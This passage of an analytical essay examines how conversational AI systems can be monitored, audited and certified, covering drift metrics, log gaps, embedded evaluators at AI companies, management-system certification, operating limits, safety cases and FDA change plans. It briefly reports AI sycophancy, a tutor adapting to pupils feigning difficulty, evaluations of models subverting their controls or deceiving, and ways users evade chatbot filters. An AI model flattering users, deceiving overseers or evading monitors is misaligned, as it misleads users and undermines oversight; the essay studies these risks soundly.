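ETSI cites a rule of thumb that index values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate major drift. The company sets its limit at 0.20. In the sample report, the index is 0.27 and has been over the limit for three days in a row, so the forecaster becomes temporarily non-conformant. The company has eight days to retrain it on recent data and adjust how it processes its inputs.

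The index measures changes in the inputs, which may not cause errors. A garden furniture sale could push it over the limit while the forecasts stay accurate. More seriously for conversations, the index can stay at zero while the interaction changes completely.

Suppose a tutoring system's provider sorts pupils' messages into attempts and requests for the solution. In September every pupil sends an equal mix of the two. By December half the pupils send only attempts and the other half send only requests. Attempts still make up 50% of all messages, so the index is zero even though half the pupils now get their answers from the system.

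An index based on each pupil's share of attempts would detect this, and one based on which kind of message follows which, or on the length of conversations, might too. The provider has to choose such measures before it knows what will change, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the length of a conversation.

A gradual shift can also go undetected if the provider keeps renewing the baseline. If the share of requests rises from 50% to 75% in monthly steps of five points, the index is only about 0.01 when the provider compares each month with the one before, but 0.27 when it compares the final month with the original data. A provider that retrains monthly and always uses its latest training data as the baseline would therefore see no drift. Retraining can also contribute to the drift, as it did with the earlier tutor that adjusted itself to pupils who pretended to be stuck.

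### What logs leave out

Logs record the exchange between the user and the system, but much of the harm happens outside that exchange. In the British medical trial, the transcripts alone would have shown which conditions the chatbots suggested, but not which ones the users settled on. ETSI counts incident reports as evidence, which helps when a patient or doctor connects an injury with the chatbot and reports it.

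Users who quit no longer appear in the logs, so measured satisfaction can rise even if the product hasn't changed. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are satisfied, and 150 of the dissatisfied users quit. Satisfaction among the remaining users is then 800/850, or 94%, up from 80%. Following everyone who started in a given month, including those who quit, would correct the figure, but the provider would have to contact people who no longer use its product.

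Slow changes in belief or dependence are even harder to detect, because no single message need cross a threshold. Auditors can see from logs that someone who used a chatbot three times a week now uses it thirty times, but not whether she has stopped calling her friends, or whether she was already lonely and would be worse off without it. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to survey users before they start and at intervals afterwards, and compare them with similar people who don't use it. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor substitute, as the GPT-4o update showed.

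### Reading private conversations

Someone also has to read conversations to check the automatic measurements. If the support assistant's true leak rate is 0.6% and its detector misses half, about 300 of the 99,700 unflagged outputs contain a leak. A person who read 1,000 of those outputs at random would find about three leaks. Finding 100 leaks, enough to see what kinds the detector misses, would mean reading about 33,000 customer tickets.

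Monitoring also creates new copies of sensitive material. ETSI lists user inputs and system outputs among the evidence to document, and the company in its example keeps the evidence from its scans for 180 days. Evidence of a leak may well contain the leaked data. ETSI requires encryption and limits access to authorised staff, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Reviewing conversations is more intrusive when users tell a chatbot about their illnesses and marriages. Users who know that strangers may read their messages might leave things out, and missing details were already a common problem in the medical trial. A provider can reduce the intrusion by using software to do the counting, asking users for consent before a person reads anything, and keeping only the verdicts. But an outside auditor who receives only the verdicts can't check them.

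### Who checks the provider

In ETSI's self-assessment mode, the provider selects the requirements, designs the metrics, runs the measurements, reviews the results, records the status and announces it. ETSI asks the provider to remain independent and objective throughout, which is hard for a company judging its own product. Automation prevents the provider from quietly ignoring a poor measurement, but the provider could still choose a lenient metric.

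In the third-party mode, an outside body makes the judgement and, where applicable, must verify or formally accept the provider's scope and metrics. The body still relies on evidence the provider collects. An auditor could check that evidence by drawing its own sample from the raw logs and planting its own test cases. It would also need to know what the provider had decided not to measure, which is easier to learn from inside the company.

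### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work within the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this in September. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, holds that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use models internally long before release. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo now does this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

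Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

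The first results, published three weeks later, show how much those redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

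METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders would probably not have heard of this disagreement if Anthropic had only assessed itself, though they still have to take much of METR's reasoning about the company on trust.

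OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers four organisations, each with its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

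METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Such a test addresses the weakness in ETSI's support-ticket example, where nobody had established how many leaks the detector missed.

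The fourth organisation, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing its internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model, models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

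Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to the company's internal messages. She adds that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, who could tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments,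 that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Payment is a smaller concern for these evaluators than for the auditors whom platforms pay under the Digital Services Act. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes none for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing credit. The evaluators still depend on the companies for continued access.

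### Access without a pass mark

Embedded assessors can investigate any question within their permitted scope, but they often have no stated requirement to check their findings against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" implies more than the science can yet support. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. By contrast, ETSI's method gives a definite verdict, but only on what the provider chose to measure.

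The results may also be hard to reproduce, because another team might ask different questions and talk to different employees. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A fixed schedule would help with comparisons over time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model.

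OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they won't show whether ChatGPT's users become more dependent on it over a year. But the same kind of access could help answer that question. An assessor inside the company that makes a medicines chatbot could read complaints, draw its own sample of conversations with patients' consent, and ask engineers which failures don't show up on their dashboards.

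### When the first failure is grave

Live use supplies far more conversations than any test before release. If a medicines chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 598 conversations has a 94% chance of missing the fault. In a million real conversations a week, the fault will occur about 100 times a week. Monitoring also covers the memories the system stores from real users, as well as topics and updates that didn't exist when the provider ran its tests.

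But it detects a failure only after the failure has happened. If the monitor catches a share s of failures, each independently of the others, then on average

1 / s

failures occur up to and including the first one it catches. With a monitor that catches half, that is two, however rare the failure is. More follow until somebody acts. At 100 failures a week, a provider that reviews its results weekly could let about 100 patients receive the bad advice before it sees the first report.

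A company whose assistant leaks an email address can usually apologise and fix the fault. But if a chatbot tells patients to double their dose of a blood thinner, revoking its conformity status won't undo the harm. Releasing a new version to 1% of users first would cut a week's failures from about 100 to one, but an average of two failures would still occur before the monitor catches one.

The provider therefore has to look for grave failures before release, using simulated patients, experts and red teams. ETSI calls for an assessment whenever a provider deploys a new model. However, the support-ticket check scans production logs and sampled outputs, and an unreleased version has no production logs. Before releasing a new version of the medicines chatbot, the provider would have to generate conversations about dangerous doses itself and check the replies.

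## Certifying the organisation or limiting the conditions of use

Testing and monitoring cannot rule out every harmful conversation, but a provider can still make a defensible claim to buyers if the claim is narrower than "this system is safe". The provider can have its organisation certified, restrict how people use the product, set out an argument for the product's safety, or agree future changes with a regulator in advance.

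### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses how its systems could affect people, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, and the organisation may omit any of them if it explains why. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product.

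To certify a company, an outside body reads its documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year. The company proposes the certificate's scope, so a buyer needs to check that it covers the team that makes the chatbot.

Records are much easier to audit than conversations because they stay the same when someone examines them. Suppose a tutoring company requires a safety test before every release and has made 60 releases. An auditor picks 20 at random and finds a test report for each. If seven or more of the 60 releases had lacked a report, the chance of this result would be under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most six did. A second auditor could check the same 20 files and get the same answer, but neither auditor would know from this check whether the tests were any good.

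One argument for certifying organisations is that a release procedure can outlast dozens of product versions. Manheim and colleagues add that some faults, such as those from deliberately corrupted training data, are invisible in the finished system. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because they can't judge safety from the final result alone. However, they also want audits to cover a company's safety culture and want auditing standards to change as the technology does, and a fixed list of controls can't ensure either.

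An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may claim that its management system conforms to that standard. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, the organisation may not put the certification mark on a product or use the mark in a way that suggests the product conforms. A banner reading "ISO-certified AI tutor" would therefore be misleading.

The European quality-management standard drafted for the AI Act, prEN 18286, is closer to the law, but it too covers the organisation rather than its products. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to conform to the act's quality-management article. They would still have to show separately that their products are accurate and robust.

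### What paperwork can hide

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites research from the 1990s that describes auditing as a way of turning something untrustworthy into a form that "the public can be comfortable with". An audit could produce that comfort without making the product safer.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system while it filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, audited the quality system in announced visits, and the company hid the silicone from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

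A management system can also fail without fraud. An auditor would probably have found that OpenAI followed its release procedure for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy, as an organisation with a working management system should, but this could not help the people who had already used that version.

From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a pilot called Pre-Cert to test assessing companies instead of individual products. Software makers with a good record would have faced lighter review of each device. The FDA concluded that it would need a change in the law to adopt the approach. At a meeting in November 2025, a software company's chief executive urged the agency to revisit the idea, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

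Certifying the organisation gives a school reason to expect that the provider will investigate complaints and keep records. The certificate should count as evidence about the provider and be used alongside a test of the tutor.

### Operating limits, from motorways to conversations

Makers of automated cars limit what they claim by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The first version of UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, limited such systems to 60 km/h and to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing lanes. When the car reaches the edge of its domain, the system signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops.

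The maker needs evidence that the car drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when it is about to leave them, and then hands over control or stops safely. The maker may claim safe operation only under those conditions.

A chatbot provider could set similar limits, but they differ in how well software can enforce them:

| Limit | Enforcement | How a pupil could get round it |
|---|---|---|
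| At most 30 replies per session | The software ends the session | Start another session |
| No memory | The software stores nothing between sessions | Paste in the last conversation |
| Ages 11 to 14 | The school issues the accounts | Lend the account to a younger brother |
| Maths homework only | A classifier blocks other topics | Disguise the request as a maths problem |
| No pupils in crisis | A classifier looks for signs of distress | Give no sign of it |

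Software can enforce the first two limits exactly, because it only has to count replies or delete a file. These limits also make testing easier. With memory off, every session starts from the same state, and with a cap on replies, testers can run conversations to the maximum length. But a cap on one session doesn't limit how much a pupil uses the tutor. If every reply carries the same independent risk, ten sessions of 20 replies are as risky as one session of 200. The cap reduces the risk per reply only if long conversations make the chatbot behave worse, as happened with the website version of ChatGPT-4o.

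A topic limit depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose pupils send a million messages, 2% of them off topic. If the classifier catches 95% of these, 1,000 still get through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the maths questions, those 9,800 messages make up about a third of everything it blocks. Loosening the filter would block fewer maths questions but let more off-topic messages through.

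### When a conversation crosses the limit

The limits of a topic are harder to define than those of a motorway. A pupil stuck on an equation might write that she is stupid and that nobody would miss her. Her message is part of a maths session, but it may also be a sign of suicidal thoughts. Stopping is often a safe fallback for a car at low speed, but a chatbot that ends the conversation could leave the pupil alone when she most needs help. The provider therefore has to test what the tutor does outside its domain, including whether it alerts an adult who is available to respond.

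A conversation can also cross a limit gradually, with no single message marking the change. The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a system may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. An assessor who read only the opening replies might put the system in a lower risk class than its later replies warrant.

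In November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to assess a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe only to adults aged 22 or over who had major depression and were not in therapy. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a comprehensive medical evaluation before a prescription, a plan for worsening symptoms, and perhaps a one-tap button to connect the patient to help. It also suggested that the software monitor and limit screen time.

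The agency then proposed relaxing the limits step by step: the chatbot would be sold without a prescription, then diagnose depression by itself, then treat several conditions. The committee thought each version riskier than the prescription device, and the multi-condition version the riskiest. It also wanted much stronger evidence before children or adolescents used such a device. These were expert judgements about a hypothetical product, so they show which limits the committee considered important but don't measure how much risk each one removes.

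Limbic's Unpacked, a real service with similar limits, has since joined an FDA pilot. It delivers therapy for depression and anxiety through an AI voice agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes scheduled 20-minute phone calls for people on Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. According to MedTech Dive, a clinician oversees the treatment and the service excludes people with certain conditions. An appointment system can enforce the session length and people can check who is eligible, but neither controls what a patient says on the phone.

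When an AI system converses in open-ended language, its provider can set useful limits on the circumstances of a conversation, but only approximate limits on its content. For example, a provider can defensibly state that it tested an AI tutor with memory off and at most 30 replies per conversation. If it says that the tutor discusses only maths, it should also report how often the topic filter fails.

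### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, analysis or records. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for self-driving vehicles. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the writers of the case must consider, but leaves them to choose and justify their own safety targets. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements during use that would reveal false assumptions.

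For a tutoring chatbot, the overall claim might be that pupils very rarely receive a harmful reply that no adult notices. The provider could support it with three smaller claims:

- the model writes a harmful reply in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations
- the filter misses at most 10% of those replies
- the system fails to alert a teacher to at most 20% of the replies that the filter misses.

Multiplying the three rates gives

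0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or one conversation in 50,000. An assessor reading the argument can see that this depends on where the 10% and 20% came from. If the provider measured them on ordinary harmful text, they may not apply to the replies the model actually gets wrong. Slang that confuses the model may also confuse the filter and the alert system. If they miss 60% and 50% of such replies, the rate is

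0.001 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0003,

or about one in 3,300. The provider could find out by testing the three safeguards together on conversations in which the model had failed.

Setting out the argument like this makes disagreements specific and lets a provider combine user trials, simulated conversations and records, even though they can't be measured on a common scale. The holder may claim that an assessor found the argument adequate for the stated use. Because this is a judgement about reasoning, two competent assessors could disagree, and the result is not repeatable in the metrological sense.

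A safety case also fails if its authors assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A chatbot provider might make the same mistake by citing millions of past conversations in which nobody complained.

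### Grading the assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers, to show the difference when two providers could make the same claim on very different evidence. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely considerably on what the company tells them. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify continuously and have enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a general baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It says the two highest levels need further research.

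These levels grade confidence in an auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the product. Suppose two auditors each report that an AI tutor fails in 0.4% of conversations. The first read the provider's summary, while the second drew a sample from the raw logs and marked it independently. The second auditor's report deserves more confidence. An auditor with excellent access might also conclude, with high assurance, that a system is dangerous.

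The certificate holder may claim that an auditor checked a specific statement at a specific assurance level. The level should always appear with the statement, because a buyer who sees only "AAL-2" could easily mistake it for a safety rating. Giving auditors more access does not enable them to measure something for which no method exists, such as a pupil's growing reliance on an AI tutor.

### Changes agreed in advance

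Safety cases and operating limits apply to a system as its provider described it, but the provider will want to improve it. FDA lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a medical device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, which describes the final guidance of August 2025, stresses that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly.

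The FDA authorises a device together with a set of future versions. This resembles the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes, except that under the Act many providers assess those changes themselves. To claim that its latest version falls within the authorised plan, the holder needs evidence that the version passed the plan's tests and that those tests would have caught a bad version.

Repeated attempts weaken that evidence. Suppose the planned test gives a substandard version a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer independently tests 12 substandard versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is

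1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The plan should therefore require the manufacturer to report every attempt. It should also require new test conversations for each attempt and make the test stricter as attempts accumulate.

A plan for future changes works well for a change that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, such as retraining a scan reader on images from another brand of scanner. It works less well for a chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying model, because the manufacturer can promise to rerun its tests but can't say in advance which new behaviours they should cover.

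### What FDA's advisers said and what the agency did next

According to the agency's summary of the November 2025 meeting, an FDA official explained change control plans, but the committee did not address them in its discussion. Committee members asked for strong monitoring because generative models change continually. They wanted the manufacturer to watch for drift and overuse, give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm, and keep the device from expanding beyond its intended use.

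Speakers at the meeting disagreed about who should evaluate the systems. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, said models change so fast that developers must evaluate them continuously while FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine drift before authorising a device. He also warned that companies might use an authorisation to defend themselves against patients who had suffered harm. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research thought constantly changing systems were nearly impossible to evaluate, especially with FDA's limited staff.

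Jacobson's proposal makes good use of a small agency, but it has the same weakness as management-system certification. An audit of the process would show that Therabot's makers had run their tests, but FDA would still need some results of its own to know whether those tests worked.

In January 2026, FDA began accepting expressions of interest in TEMPO, the pilot that Limbic later joined. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may let selected manufacturers supply devices before authorisation for use in clinician-supervised care. The devices must not have the potential for serious risk. Manufacturers collect data on patient outcomes and should eventually use those data to apply for authorisation. FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including one that covers depression and anxiety.

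The discussion paper followed on 18 August. FDA is considering testing generative devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical settings. Patricia Areán, a psychologist, had suggested a similar model at the November meeting. Clinical confirmation could include "shadow deployment", in which a device runs alongside real care without affecting it. This tests the device on real inputs, but it doesn't test how patients would react to the device's replies, because they never see them.

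According to Arnold & Porter, FDA presents change control plans as one of several ways to manage updates, ranging from internal records to approval before each change. The paper also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to a supplier's model. Suppliers could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about their models, which device makers could refer to in their applications. The agency might then learn more about a model than the device maker knows, but only if the supplier submits the information.

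FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, Innolitics welcomes the idea because it would save manufacturers money and give FDA more evidence, though Innolitics is a consultancy that serves those manufacturers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that FDA's paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should derive acceptance criteria for a device with such varied outputs. Those criteria are needed to set a pass mark for a change control plan or a later benchmark.

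The paper is not binding. FDA received hundreds of comments on it, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The agency told MedTech Dive that it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI. It has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices as under development. The chatbots that most people confide in remain outside this system because their makers don't market them as medical devices.

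### A certificate for a tutoring chatbot

Suppose the maker of a fictional maths tutor called Larch wants to tell schools that "this system is safe for children". That sentence names no version, age group or kind of harm, and nobody could say what evidence would refute it. An independent laboratory could replace it with this statement:

> From 11 January to 26 March 2027, we tested Larch 4.2 with the model version, hidden instructions and filters listed in the annex. We recruited 2,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 from 60 schools. Each held one conversation in English about maths homework, through a school account. Memory was off, and the software limited each conversation to 30 replies. Two teachers read each conversation. They found a harmful reply, as defined in the annex, in four of the 2,000 (0.20%). Assuming that the pupils are independent and representative of the stated group, we are 95%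 confident that the rate under these conditions is below 0.46%. The agreed limit was 0.5%. This statement expires on 31 July 2027. It remains valid after the changes to layout and spelling listed in the annex. We will withdraw it if the provider changes anything else without a new assessment, if we confirm that Larch failed to alert a school to a pupil's mention of self-harm, or if teachers find harmful replies in ten or more of 1,000 conversations sampled at random in any month.

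Each limit in the statement matches a condition of the test. A school that switched memory on, or gave Larch to eight-year-olds, could no longer rely on the result. The expiry date is a judgement, since there is no formula for when pupils will have changed how they use the tutor. The end of the school year is a sensible choice because new pupils arrive after it.

The monthly check would rarely lead to the certificate being withdrawn by mistake. A tutor exactly at the 0.5% limit has about a 3% chance of reaching ten harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000. But a tutor with a true rate of 1%, twice the limit, has only about a 54% chance of reaching ten, so it would often keep its certificate for another month.

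### What the school still does not know

If the 30 pupils in a class each hold 50 conversations, a rate of 0.2% gives an expected three conversations out of 1,500 with a harmful reply. At the upper limit, the expected number is about seven. The school would have to read the annex to find out whether "harmful" means a sarcastic remark or advice to skip meals.

The teachers may also have missed some harmful replies. If they caught only 80%, the upper limit would rise to about 0.57% (0.46% / 0.8), and Larch would no longer meet the requirement. Pupils from the same school may have shared tricks for getting round the filter, in which case 2,000 conversations carry less information than the calculation assumes. Pupils who knew that teachers would read their messages may have behaved better than they would at home.

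The test provides little evidence about rare cases. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations had an 82% chance of not appearing. If two pupils mentioned self-harm and Larch alerted the school both times, its true success rate could still be as low as 22% at the same confidence level. The laboratory would have to simulate many such conversations to test that safeguard properly, and report them separately. If only 100 of the pupils had dyslexia and none of them received a harmful reply, the rate for such pupils could still be nearly 3%.

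The school also has to trust that the model supplier hasn't changed the model without telling anyone. Because each pupil held a single conversation, the laboratory couldn't observe whether pupils come to depend on Larch over a year. The tests measured only harm, so a school that wants to know whether Larch improves pupils' maths would need a trial comparing pupils who use it with pupils who don't.
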